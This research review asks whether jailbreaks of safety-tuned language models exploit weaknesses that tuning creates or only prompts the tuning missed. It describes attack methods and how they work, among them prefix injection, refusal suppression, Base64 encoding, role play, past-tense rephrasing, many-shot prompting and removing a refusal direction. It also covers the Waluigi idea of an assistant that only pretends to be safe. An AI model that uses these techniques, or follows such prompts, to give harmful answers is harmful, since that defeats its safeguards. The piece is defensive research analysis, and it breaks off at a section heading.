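# Do jailbreaks exploit weaknesses made by safety tuning, or only inputs it did not cover?

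## The two explanations and why they are hard to separate

A large language model is a program that predicts and continues text. The models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can explain chemistry and write code. Some of what they could explain would help a person do harm, so their developers train them to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input designed to make such a model answer a request it would refuse if asked plainly. For example, a person can reword the request, put it in a story or encode it.

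Safety work has made some jailbreaks harder to find but has not eliminated them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks, techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested, although its *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that experts now need longer to find them in some models. The industry is also still working on the problem. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released a first framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

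One explanation for why jailbreaks work is that safety training creates a weakness attackers can exploit. The other is that the training works on prompts that resemble its examples and becomes less effective on prompts that don't, as any learned behaviour does. Developers should broaden the data if the problem is missing examples, but if the training itself creates the weakness, more data of the same kind will recreate it, and they need a different way of tuning.

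### How a model comes to refuse

A request for instructions on folding a paper aeroplane can serve as a harmless stand-in for a forbidden request. In this example, a developer has decided that its model must never give those instructions.

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's training into three stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. One complete training of this kind is called a pretraining run, and it produces a base model. The base model has learned a lot about paper aeroplanes, but if someone types "How do I fold a paper aeroplane?" it may well continue with more questions, because web pages often list questions. The second stage, instruction tuning, trains the model on requests paired with good answers, and it now explains how to fold the aeroplane. A model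 trained this far without any safety data is called a helpful-only model. In the third stage, safety tuning, the developer adds forbidden requests paired with refusals or safe answers, and the model starts to decline such requests.

Real training recipes blur these stages. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used a public recipe called Tülu 3, which mixes safety examples with ordinary instructions in one stage and trains the model on preferences between answers in a later one.

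The coverage of safety data is the range of harms, phrasings and attack styles in its prompts. Its form is how the safe answers begin, how long they run and how the training scores them. Both tend to be narrow. Jain and colleagues observe that safety datasets are often much smaller and less diverse than pretraining data, and generally in English, even though the model can read other languages and formats. They also note that the refusals vary little and often repeat some version of "I can't explain".

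### What counts as a successful jailbreak

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a successful jailbreak in a way that later papers still build on. An attacker who wants an answer to a prompt $P$ submits a modified prompt $P'$. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to $P$ and fails if the model refuses. The outcome is unclear if the model misunderstands or goes off topic. In the paper's tests of Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, 91% of the outcomes were unclear when requests were written in a simple letter-substitution cipher, and these are hard to attribute to safety training.

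*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a failure of invariance. The output changes when it should not, because only the surface of the prompt has changed and the intent is the same. For example, a user who asks for a paper aeroplane wants the same thing whether they ask plainly or have a character in a play ask for it.

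The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack. This number can mislead because models answer some supposedly harmful requests without any attack. The attack effect corrects for this by subtracting the rate at which the same model answers the same requests asked plainly. Wei and colleagues sent 32 harmful prompts unchanged, and GPT-4 answered 3% of them (a single prompt) while Claude v1.3 answered none. The best single attack on each model raised those figures to 94% and 84%, so the attack effects were 91 and 84 percentage points. Both models are long superseded, but the comparison method is sound.

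The plain requests must also get as many tries as the attack does. If a model answers a plain request with probability $p$ each time, the chance of at least one answer in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) work this out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* for a published method that drew 392 responses per request. Even $p=0.01$ then gives a success rate of about 98%. They also sent 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model from 2023, fifty times each with the randomness of its output turned up, and counted a prompt as answered if any of the fifty replies complied. By that count, the model answered 83% of the prompts. In an earlier evaluation that used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model. Some of the 160 prompts were hardly harmful, such as one asking for tips on adult dating apps.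 When a study compares fifty tries with an attack to one try without it, the difference may reflect little more than the number of tries.

### Stating the explanations precisely

Distribution shift is a difference between the prompts a model was tuned on and the prompts it receives. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes failure under such a shift as a classic and extensively studied problem, and counts adversarial examples as one kind of shift. On this explanation, safety tuning teaches the model to refuse prompts similar to its training examples. A jailbreak makes a request different enough from those examples that the model answers it, as instruction tuning had already trained it to do.

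This explanation makes two predictions. An attack may push the tuned model back towards its untuned behaviour but should not make it worse than that, and adding examples of the missing kind to the training should repair the failure. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) gives a clear example from an earlier generation of models. Models that refused harmful requests in the present tense often failed to refuse the same requests in the past tense (phrased like "How did people fold paper aeroplanes?"). The paper attributes this to past-tense prompts lying outside the refusal data, and reports that fine-tuning directly on such prompts could produce correct refusals.

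Tuning-induced exploitability is the rival explanation, and it comes in a strong and a weak form that are easy to run together.

The strong form says that under attack the safety-tuned model behaves worse than the same model without safety tuning. With $S(a)$ for the success rate of attack $a$, the claim is that for some attack

$$S_{\text{tuned}}(a) > S_{\text{untuned}}(a).$$

A large attack effect does not establish the strong form. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a helpful-only model explains paper aeroplanes 95% of the time whether or not anyone attacks it, while the tuned version does so 2% of the time when asked plainly and 80% of the time under attack. The attack effect is 78 points for the tuned model and zero for the helpful-only one, but the tuned model is safer under attack, 80% against 95%. Testing the strong form therefore requires comparing the two models' success rates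 under attack.

Under the weak form, the attack works through a feature that the tuning installed, even if the tuned model is still safer than the base model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) gives the standard illustration. In many current models, the safety-tuned version differs from the base model almost entirely in the first few words of its output, and some attacks target exactly those words, for instance by fixing them in advance. Once the reply has begun as an explanation of folding, the safety tuning has little effect on the rest.

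One can reasonably object to calling this a weakness that tuning made. A burglar who picks a lock exploits the lock's design, but the house would not be safer without a lock. This objection rebuts the idea that safety tuning does net harm. The practical question raised by the weak form is whether a better-designed safeguard, trained on the same prompts, would have held, and the objection leaves that open.

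### Inherited weaknesses and deliberate search

Two further possibilities get confused with these explanations. The first is that a jailbreak may exploit an inherited weakness, one that comes from pretraining and survives tuning. Chang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that pretraining matters. They took 25 pretraining datasets and, for each, three base models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They gave every base model the same safety tuning twice, with the examples in a different order each time, for a total of 150 models of about a billion parameters. They then collected 20 responses from each model to each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts and measured how similar any two models were in which prompts succeeded.

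Two tuned copies of one base model were vulnerable to almost the same jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.984 after a correction for sampling noise. Models from different pretraining runs on the same data correlated at 0.811, and models from different data at 0.779. So among these models, which jailbreaks work depends heavily on chance differences in pretraining that the developer neither chose nor recorded. But the choice of pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often a model breaks.

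These correlations explain why the models differ from one another, but explain less of what they have in common. Even the least related pairs of models agreed at 0.779, and that agreement could come from the safety tuning they all received, the strength of some attacks, or something general about language models.

The other possibility is deliberate search. An attacker who tries many inputs and keeps whatever works will find failures in any imperfect system, whatever caused the imperfection. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes this. Let the impact $I$ be 1 when attack $a$ on request $x$ produces a bad output and 0 otherwise. An attacker who must use the same attack on every request can achieve at best $V_{\text{worst}}=\sup_a \mathbb{E}_x[I(a,x)]$. An attacker who can choose a different attack for each request achieves $V_{\text{opt}}=\mathbb{E}_x[\sup_a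 I(a,x)]$. If the adaptive attacker has all the fixed attacks available, $V_{\text{opt}}\ge V_{\text{worst}}$, because they can choose the same attack every time. The average over a distribution of fixed attacks is no higher than $V_{\text{worst}}$. In an experiment by Wei and colleagues, the best single attack broke GPT-4 on 94% of prompts and Claude v1.3 on 84%, and both figures rose to 100% when a prompt counted as broken if any of 28 attacks succeeded.

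Older work on question answering suggests that adversarial search also finds less predictable failures. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) compared models on naturally different text and on passages built to mislead them. In both settings, models that scored well on the original test tended to score well on the new one, but scores varied more around that trend on the adversarial passages, so the original score was a less reliable predictor there.

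### Narrow data can build a narrow mechanism

The explanations are harder to separate because both can be true of the same attack. Training on narrow data can itself produce a narrow mechanism, so an attack can work both because the data did not cover it and because the tuning built a mechanism with that weakness.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, shows how this can happen. In many tuned models, one direction in the internal activations largely controls whether the model refuses, and anyone with access to those activations can suppress refusals by removing it. Labunets asks why refusal should be so concentrated, and the answer starts from the first word of the refusals in the training data. The relevant quantity is the stable rank, roughly the number of directions over which the content of a matrix spreads. For the matrix of first words that the training asks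 the model to produce, it comes to

$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k},$$

where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with word $k$. If every refusal begins with the same word the stable rank is 1, and if sixteen opening words are equally common it is 16. With a single opening, each training example pushes the model's activations in much the same direction, and the resulting refusal mechanism is easy to remove in one piece.

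To test this, Labunets trained separate versions of a one-billion-parameter model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, with refusals that drew on 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 opening words. Labunets compared the versions at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. Removing the main refusal direction weakened refusal less in the versions with more varied openings. The experiment was small and used only one model, which had already been through safety tuning. This attack also requires access to the model's internals, which ordinary users lack. Labunets doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defence.

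Still, the coverage of the prompts never changed, so it cannot explain the difference, but the form of the answers can. Training answers that are too much alike are also a flaw in the data, so bad data and bad tuning are not cleanly separate explanations. Suppose that every safety example about paper aeroplanes is a plain English question and every refusal starts with "I'm sorry". A jailbreak that rephrases the question and also steers the reply towards a different opening gets through. Either a wider range of training prompts or more varied refusals might have stopped it.

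*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) accepts that shallow refusal is a shortcut learned in training, and traces it to the way language models write, one word at a time, with each word fitted to those before it. If that is right, a model could inherit part of the weakness from pretraining, and tuning could then make it worse. That part would not come from the choice of prompts or the wording of refusals.

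### Why a single finished model cannot decide

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of jailbreaks: competing objectives, where the drive to follow instructions works against safety, and mismatched generalization, where safety training does not extend to inputs the model can otherwise handle. They tested closed commercial models without access to the training data or to untuned versions, and acknowledged that this limited them to "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses. Researchers still sort attacks into these two categories, as *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) does. But they sort attacks by design, so an attack that looks like a case of missing coverage may have worked for another reason.

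A single finished model is also only one sample of what its training could have produced. Chang and colleagues ranked 91 attack templates on each of their models. When two models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the same template ranked best on both in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when only the order of the tuning examples differed. Someone who bases a theory of safety tuning on a template that defeats one model may therefore be explaining an accident of that model's pretraining run.

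A comparison that changes only one thing could decide between the two explanations. Testing the strong form requires a control without safety tuning, attacked in the same way as the tuned model. A helpful-only model is a better control than a base model, which may fail to answer because it does not follow instructions. But clean controls are hard to find. The standard instruction-tuning recipe in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) already includes some refusal examples. The paper studies safety data added during pretraining, so even a base model may have had some safety training.

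Scoring errors can also distort this comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both truly fail half the time, with an automated judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems, the measured jailbreak success rates are 60% and 46%. Tuned and untuned models write quite differently, so the judge's errors could account for an entire gap of that size between them.

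Researchers can also test the explanations by changing the safety data. They can add new kinds of prompt without changing the style of the refusals, or keep the prompts and rewrite the refusals, as Labunets did. If a jailbreak stops working only when similar prompts are added, a gap in coverage is the more likely cause. If it stops working when only the refusals change, that suggests the jailbreak exploits the mechanism that tuning built.

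Comparing models trained differently can help show where a weakness comes from. If an attack carries over between models that share a pretraining run but have different safety data, that suggests they inherited the weakness from pretraining. If it works across unrelated base models tuned on the same safety data, that suggests the weakness comes from the tuning. Chang and colleagues tried a version of this test by swapping in other public safety data for three of their base models. The extra agreement from sharing a pretraining run barely changed (0.178 against 0.175).

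Measurements of a model's internals can show whether an attack acts on something safety tuning added. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, can test whether the model still encodes the information that a disguised request is harmful. Jain and colleagues compared models before and after safety tuning and found that tuning makes a small change to the weights that responds mainly to unsafe inputs, and that successful jailbreaks barely activate it. This result fits both explanations, because the prompts may have fallen outside what the safety data covered, or the tuning may have built a detector too narrow to catch them. Finding out which requires changing the training.

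## Theoretical arguments for each explanation

Researchers need to know what result each explanation predicts before they change a model's training to test which is correct. Working this out is hard because the best-known theories of jailbreaking don't correspond exactly to the two explanations.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of jailbreaks. In one, competing objectives, a prompt sets the goals of training, such as predicting text, following instructions and staying safe, against each other. In one of their attacks, prefix injection, the prompt asks the model to begin its answer with a cheerful, harmless-looking phrase. Developers penalize models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model tends to write the phrase. It is then unlikely to refuse, because refusals rarely follow eager agreement in the text it learned from.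 Another attack, refusal suppression, gives the model style rules that forbid the usual wording of a refusal.

They also ran controls to check that the content of these instructions mattered. GPT-4 answered 22% of their 32 harmful prompts under prefix injection, but only 6% when a plain greeting replaced the cheerful phrase. It answered 25% under refusal suppression, but none when they inverted the rules to encourage apologies. The controls are sensible because the altered prompts lose only the part that should create the conflict. However, the numbers are small, with 22% and 6% representing seven prompts and two, and prefix injection never worked on Claude v1.3.

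Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to what developers optimize. Their example is InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, whose training objective has roughly this form:

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})+\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[\log \pi]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $r$ is the reward for answers that people prefer. The middle term penalizes the model for diverging from the base model, and the last term rewards it for predicting ordinary text. Suppose the base model would refuse with probability $q$ after a cheerful opening. A tuned model that always refuses after such an opening incurs a penalty of about $\lambda\log(1/q)$, which is large when $q$ is tiny.

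But the penalty only applies to prompts used in training. If no training prompt included a request for a cheerful opening, training never balanced the reward for refusing against the penalty for departing from the base model on that kind of prompt. The model's response then depends on how it generalizes from the prompts it was trained on. So an attack designed around competing objectives may still succeed because of a gap in coverage.

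The competing-objectives explanation doesn't support the strong form of tuning-induced exploitability either. The tendency to follow instructions comes from instruction tuning, and a helpful-only model has it too, with no safety training to counteract it. The weak form fits better, at least for refusal suppression, which targets the stock phrases that models learn in safety tuning.

Mismatched generalization is distribution shift in which the model still understands the prompt. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. When they encoded harmful requests this way and asked for encoded answers, GPT-4 answered 34% of them and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, and 91% of its outcomes were unclear because it mostly couldn't read the requests. They conclude that a larger model can be vulnerable to attacks that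 a smaller one can't understand, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Uncovered inputs do not seem to fully explain even the Base64 attack. GPT-4 answered 9% of requests when only the request was in Base64 and 6% when only the reply was. No partial version of the attack got above 16%. Encoded requests are presumably far from anything in the safety data, yet GPT-4 refused most of them when it could reply in plain English. Wei and colleagues infer that the text a model has already written affects whether it refuses. If so, the attack's success depends on how the model learned to phrase refusals as well as on the range of prompts in its safety training.

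Their results on role play give the best evidence that coverage can repair a weakness. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack in the study failed on it. The most effective one got answers from GPT-4 on 75% of prompts. However, Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, so it may have learned to reject the style of the prompt without becoming better at recognizing harm. Other kinds of attack still worked on it.

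Competing objectives and mismatched generalization can be hard to tell apart, as recent papers show. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) both classify a harmful request disguised as an educational question under competing objectives. But a model might equally answer such a request because its safety data contained few educational disguises. The 2026 paper also presents compound attacks, which combine techniques that the model resists individually, as confirmation of mismatched generalization. Combining techniques takes a prompt further from the training data, but it can also add conflicts between objectives. The strongest attacks in Wei and colleagues' study did both by combining encoding with prefix injection and refusal suppression.

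Wei and colleagues had no untuned model for comparison, so their results show that an attack's particular wording matters, but not whether safety tuning made the model easier to attack. They called for open replications of safety-trained models to fill this gap.

### The model as a mixture of good and bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical argument that applies to tuned and untuned models alike. They give each sentence a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good), and write the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

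$$\mathbb{P}=\alpha\,\mathbb{P}_-+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the share of the ill-behaved part before anyone enters a prompt. It is tiny for a model that almost never explains paper aeroplanes.

The next quantity, $\beta$, measures how easy it is to tell the two parts apart. Take a run of sentences $s$ drawn from the ill-behaved part, followed by one more sentence $s'$ from the same source. The parts are $\beta$-distinguishable if, on average and for a run of any length,

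$$\log\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s'\mid s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s'\mid s)}>\beta.$$

The last quantity, $\gamma$, is a negative number, and the ill-behaved part's average score is at most $\gamma$ for every prompt.

A prompt shifts the balance between the parts. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt $s$ the weight of the ill-behaved part becomes

$$w(s)=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}}.$$

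If the attacker writes sentences typical of the ill-behaved part, each one multiplies the odds in its favour by about $e^{\beta}$. Repeated multiplication soon overcomes even a very small starting weight. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt will bring the model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$, with a length in sentences of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right).$$

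In the formula, safety tuning lowers $\alpha$ by making bad behaviour rarer, which lengthens the prompt a jailbreak needs. Tuning may also raise $\beta$ by sharpening the distinction between the two parts, which shortens the prompt. Suppose a base model's good and bad text overlap a lot, so that refusals to explain paper aeroplanes sometimes include a hint about the folds. A sentence about folding is then weak evidence of which part produced the text. If tuning removes every such hint from the well-behaved part, the same sentence becomes close to conclusive.

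Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities on the pretrained and tuned chat versions of Llama 2 13B. Across their experiments on tuned models, $\log(1/\alpha)$ was between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ was between 5 and 20. For the pretrained model, $\beta$ was 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's value in the matching experiment. The table below applies the theorem with $\epsilon=0.1$. The pretrained model's weight of 1% is invented. The other values fall within the estimated ranges, except in the middle row, which shows hypothetical tuning that lowers the weight without changing $\beta$.

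| Case | $\log(1/\alpha)$ | $\beta$ | Guaranteed prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, bad part at 1% | 4.6 | 2 | 4.1 sentences |
| Tuning lowers the weight only | 20 | 2 | 11.8 sentences |
| Tuning lowers the weight and sharpens the distinction | 20 | 10 | 2.4 sentences |

In the last row, the ill-behaved part starts at about two parts in a billion, and the prompt guaranteed to work on the tuned model is still shorter than the one for the pretrained model. If real attacks followed these numbers, the strong form of tuning-induced exploitability would be true.

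The formula gives a length at which a harmful prompt certainly exists, but shorter ones may exist too, so comparing these lengths for two models doesn't show which is easier to attack. In an experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the tuned model was harder to attack, at least at first. When they fed the models bad text directly, the pretrained model began giving bad responses after one sentence, while the chat model still gave only good ones. The chat model began giving bad responses after about three sentences, as the theory suggested.

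The comparison of $\beta$ varied the prompt format as well as the tuning. The chat model received the bad sentences with the markers that open and close a user's turn, while the pretrained model, for which those markers have no meaning, received the sentences separated by line breaks. In another experiment, Wolf and colleagues gave the chat model bad text in the line-break format, and it still behaved well. Part of the fivefold difference may therefore come from the formatting. Wolf and colleagues offer the idea that tuning sharpens the distinction as an open conjecture.

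A model can always be split into two parts, since any distribution can be written as a mixture. But the theorem makes the strong assumption that the ill-behaved part stays bad after every possible prompt, including one full of refusals. The parts must also remain distinguishable as the prompt grows, though Wolf and colleagues show that $\beta$ can shrink slowly with length without ruling out a harmful prompt. They couldn't extract the true ill-behaved part from a real model, so they substituted a copy fine-tuned to behave badly. Their experiments judged each response by its first sentence and covered traits such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, which are quite different from requests for dangerous instructions.

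The theorem also guarantees less than people sometimes claim. A commenter on the forum essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* cited it as proof that a long enough jailbreak can make any possible behaviour almost certain, then withdrew the claim after rereading the paper. A prompt can only bring the model down to the level of its ill-behaved part. If that part explains the folds six times in ten and declines the other four, $\gamma$ is −0.2, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any prompt can make the model behave worse than that. The theorem also shows only that harmful prompts exist, not how hard they are to find. Another commenter pointed out that cryptographic systems also have an input that opens them, the right password, but remain secure because finding it takes too much computation.

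Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common defences. Generating $n$ answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences to the length of a prompt guaranteed to succeed, so with $\beta=10$ even a hundred answers add less than half a sentence. A fixed instruction at the start telling the model to behave adds length in proportion to the length of the instruction. In a conversation, the attacker must write more in total than in a single prompt, because the attacker's text also has to outweigh the model's refusals.

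Separate work supports the underlying idea that a prompt supplies evidence that gradually overcomes a prior. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) treated a language model as approximately Bayesian and modelled how its behaviour changes as examples are added to its prompt. Their formula predicted when examples would bring back behaviour that tuning had suppressed, in small synthetic experiments and in instruction-tuned models given many-shot jailbreaks, which fill a prompt with examples of compliance. This supports the idea that tuning often lowers the weight of a behaviour without removing it, but it doesn't test whether tuning makes the behaviour easier to bring back than it was in the base model.

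The mixture account mostly supports explanations in which tuning leaves something untouched. The ill-behaved part comes from pretraining, so it is an inherited weakness. Wolf and colleagues describe an effective attack as lying outside the distribution of the well-behaved part and inside that of the ill-behaved part, which amounts to distribution shift. The conjecture about $\beta$ is the only part of the account in which tuning itself is responsible for the weakness.

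### The Waluigi effect

A less formal argument, based on fiction, leads to a similar conjecture. Cleo Nardo named it the Waluigi effect in 2023, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. As *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes it, after a model is trained to have a desirable property, the opposite property can become easier to elicit.

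This argument assumes that a chat assistant is a character the language model plays. Training the model to play an assistant who never explains paper aeroplanes makes it favour characters who fit that description. A sincere assistant fits, but so does one who is only pretending and will explain them later. Trusted characters in stories often turn out to be villains, so a model trained on stories may treat the pretender as plausible. An attacker then only has to write a prompt that leads the character to drop the pretence. Once the character has explained how to fold a paper aeroplane, it no longer fits the sincere assistant, but a refusal never rules out the pretender, who would also refuse at first.

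The *waluigi effect* entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong counts most chatbot jailbreaks as examples of the effect, including the well-known ones that ask the model to play an assistant without rules. But a role-play attack can work whether or not tuning made the character easier to elicit. The argument therefore needs a comparison with the model before tuning, which the examples don't provide.

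The claim that the pretender must eventually win also fails as a matter of probability. Suppose the model starts out evenly divided between a sincere assistant, who always refuses, and a pretender, who refuses half the time. Each refusal doubles the odds in favour of sincerity. After $n$ refusals the probability of the pretender is

$$\frac{(1/2)^n}{1+(1/2)^n},$$

which is about 3% after five. Over a conversation of any length, the chance of ever seeing the pretender slip stays at or below 50%, because half the time there was no pretender. A limited memory changes this. If the model can take into account only the last ten exchanges, the pretender's probability never falls below 1 in 1,025, and given enough time a slip is bound to happen. But that is a story about very long conversations, and many jailbreaks work with one message.

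A reply on LessWrong, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, accepts part of the argument but limits where it applies. If the desired property is simple and both it and its opposite are already common in the training text, optimizing for the property should not make the opposite easier to elicit. On this view, a base model can already imitate a rude person, and training it to be polite adds no new information about rudeness. The same plausibly holds for refusing harmful requests, since the pretraining text contains many examples of both refusal and compliance.

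The role-play results from 2023 also fit poorly with the Waluigi effect as a general law. One popular role-play attack got answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo on 97% of Wei and colleagues' prompts, from GPT-4 on 75% and from Claude v1.3 on none. GPT-4 and Claude had both had extensive safety training, and if such training made opposite characters easier to call up, one would expect the attack to succeed more often on them. This is weak evidence against the effect, because the models also differ in size and much else. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* derives a formal mechanism that could produce the effect, by treating the model as a combination of personas and examining how they change when training constrains the whole. That mechanism still needs to be confirmed by measurements of real models before and after tuning.

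### Inner misalignment or ordinary brittleness

The forum essay on jailbreaking instead attributes the same attacks to inner misalignment, in which developers reward the right behaviour but the model acquires some other goal or rule that produces the same behaviour in training. The essay considers jailbreaks a good test case because the reward is not at fault, since no annotator marks instructions for making a nerve agent as a good answer. Models also seem able to classify such requests as harmful even while they answer them, and AI companies have every incentive to fix the problem. Yet attackers keep getting answers by translating requests, changing the tense or embedding them in a data file. The essay concludes that the models learned narrow cues that accompany harmful requests in training, rather than the simple rule against helping people do serious harm.

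Jailbreaks could be ordinary robustness failures, in which a system trained on some inputs makes mistakes on others. According to the essay, this explanation doesn't fit "models that seem to know the rule and break it anyway". Wei and colleagues similarly distinguish classic adversarial examples, which cause a model to make an error, from jailbreaks, which draw out something the model is able to do.

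The strength of this answer depends on what "know" means. A model will answer yes if a user asks plainly whether a nerve agent recipe is dangerous, but it may not detect the danger when a request for the recipe arrives in an odd format. It may also detect the danger without that detection being connected to the mechanism that produces refusals. Similarly, a person who knows a grammar rule can break it in a hurry without having adopted a different rule. Probes can directly test whether the model detects the danger.

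A commenter on the essay raised another objection, that a language model can play many characters and only a character can be aligned or misaligned. On this view, when a jailbreak brings out an assistant without rules, the usual assistant is as well-meaning as before but is no longer the one answering. Andreoletti, defending the essay, replied that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe, and that jailbreaks are strong evidence that developers cannot easily make one well-behaved character dominant under attack.

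The same critic said that many jailbreaks work by deceiving the assistant with invented circumstances in which answering would be right. A person who believed such a story would be gullible, but their values could be fine. Another commenter answered that strings of apparent gibberish also work as jailbreaks, even though they don't persuade anyone of anything. Both could be right about different attacks, which is a good reason not to draw conclusions about a model's values from jailbreaks as a whole.

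The essay and its critics agree more than they seem to about where jailbreaks come from. The essay describes a jailbreak as starting with a prompt outside the distribution of the safety training, so its account already assumes distribution shift. They disagree about what the model learned from the prompts inside that distribution. If the model learned something close to the real rule, then training on a moderately wider range of examples should also protect it against attack styles that the new examples leave out. If it learned a collection of surface cues, each addition will fix little beyond the style it covers. The essay's history of patches followed by new jailbreaks suggests surface cues, although deliberate search by attackers would produce much the same history.

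### What each explanation predicts

Testing an attack on an untuned model can confirm or rule out the strong form for that attack, but it can't distinguish missing coverage from the weak form, because in both cases the untuned model may answer at least as often as the tuned one. Changing the data is a better way to distinguish them. The predictions below are tendencies, and an attack with more than one cause would show a mixture of them.

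| Test | Missing coverage | Tuning-induced, strong form | Tuning-induced, weak form | Inherited weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same attack on an untuned control | The control answers at least as often as the tuned model | The control answers less often than the tuned model | The control may answer more often, but without using the feature that tuning added | The control has the same weakness before any safety tuning |
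| Broader prompts, same style of refusal | Attacks similar to the new prompts stop working | The attack survives or gets easier | The attack survives if it still reaches the same feature | The attack survives unless the new training overrides the weakness |
| Same prompts, different form of refusal | Little changes | The gap between tuned and untuned models changes | The attack gets weaker | Little changes |
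| Transfer between models | The attack works on models whose safety data has the same gaps | The extra vulnerability appears in models with similar tuning | The attack works on models with similar refusals, even from different base models | The attack works on models from the same pretraining run, even with different safety data |
| Internal measurements | The disguised request fails to activate the refusal mechanism | The attack uses something that tuning added to make an answer more likely than before tuning | The attack switches off or bypasses a feature that tuning added | The attack acts on features that the base model already had |

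## Comparing untuned and safety-tuned models under the same attack

The strong form of tuning-induced exploitability is awkward to test by sending one jailbreak to the same model with and without safety tuning, although this looks like the easiest method. A model without refusal training already answers most harmful requests when people ask plainly, so an attack can't make it comply much more often.

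### The ceiling problem

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a helpful-only model answers 90% of harmful requests asked plainly and 92% under some attack. A safety-tuned version of the same model answers 5% asked plainly and 60% under the attack. The attack raises the rate by 2 points for the helpful-only model and 55 points for the safety-tuned one. The strong form is still false for this attack, because the helpful-only model answers more harmful requests under it than the safety-tuned model does.

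The attack could raise the helpful-only model's answer rate by at most 10 points. Comparing odds (the chance of an answer divided by the chance of no answer) avoids this limit because odds have no maximum. The attack multiplies the helpful-only model's odds by about 1.3 and the tuned model's by about 28. By this measure too, the attack has a much larger effect on the tuned model, though the helpful-only model still answers more often under attack.

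The example doesn't settle the weak form, because success rates alone can't show whether the attack bypassed something tuning installed or used a phrasing the safety data never included.

The ceiling would also make the strong form hard to detect if it were true, because the tuned model would have to beat 92%. If it reached 96%, with 100 independent requests per model, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.3 points, so the 4-point gap could easily be chance. It would take about 280 requests per model for the gap to be two standard errors wide.

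### Choosing a control

The base model is a poor control, though it is often the easiest to obtain because developers of open models tend to publish it alongside the tuned version. It doesn't reliably follow instructions or understand chat formatting, and it may drift off topic partway through answering even a harmless request, so an attacker gets less real help from it. A tuned model may therefore give more help under attack simply because it is better at answering questions, and a careless comparison would count that as evidence for the strong form.

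Scoring can introduce the opposite error. Base models seldom refuse (though some refuse certain requests before any tuning), so a judge that counts every non-refusal as a success will give them a near-perfect rate even if the text they produce is useless. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses to requests disguised with 17 jailbreak methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that searched for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, with a rank correlation of −0.39 with the human ratings. When a study counts non-refusals as successes, part of a base model's high success rate may therefore come from the judge rather than the model.

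A helpful-only model avoids most of this. It follows instructions, uses the same chat format and answers about as competently as the safety-tuned version. Some developers have such models in house. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used one in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* to write text for their attack. Outside researchers often use a model that has been retrained to stop refusing. Souly and colleagues used Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral 8×7B whose makers had tried to train the safety tuning out. Such a model is a workable substitute, but it has had more training than a helpful-only model, and the retraining may leave traces of the earlier tuning.

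### Outcomes that leave room to move

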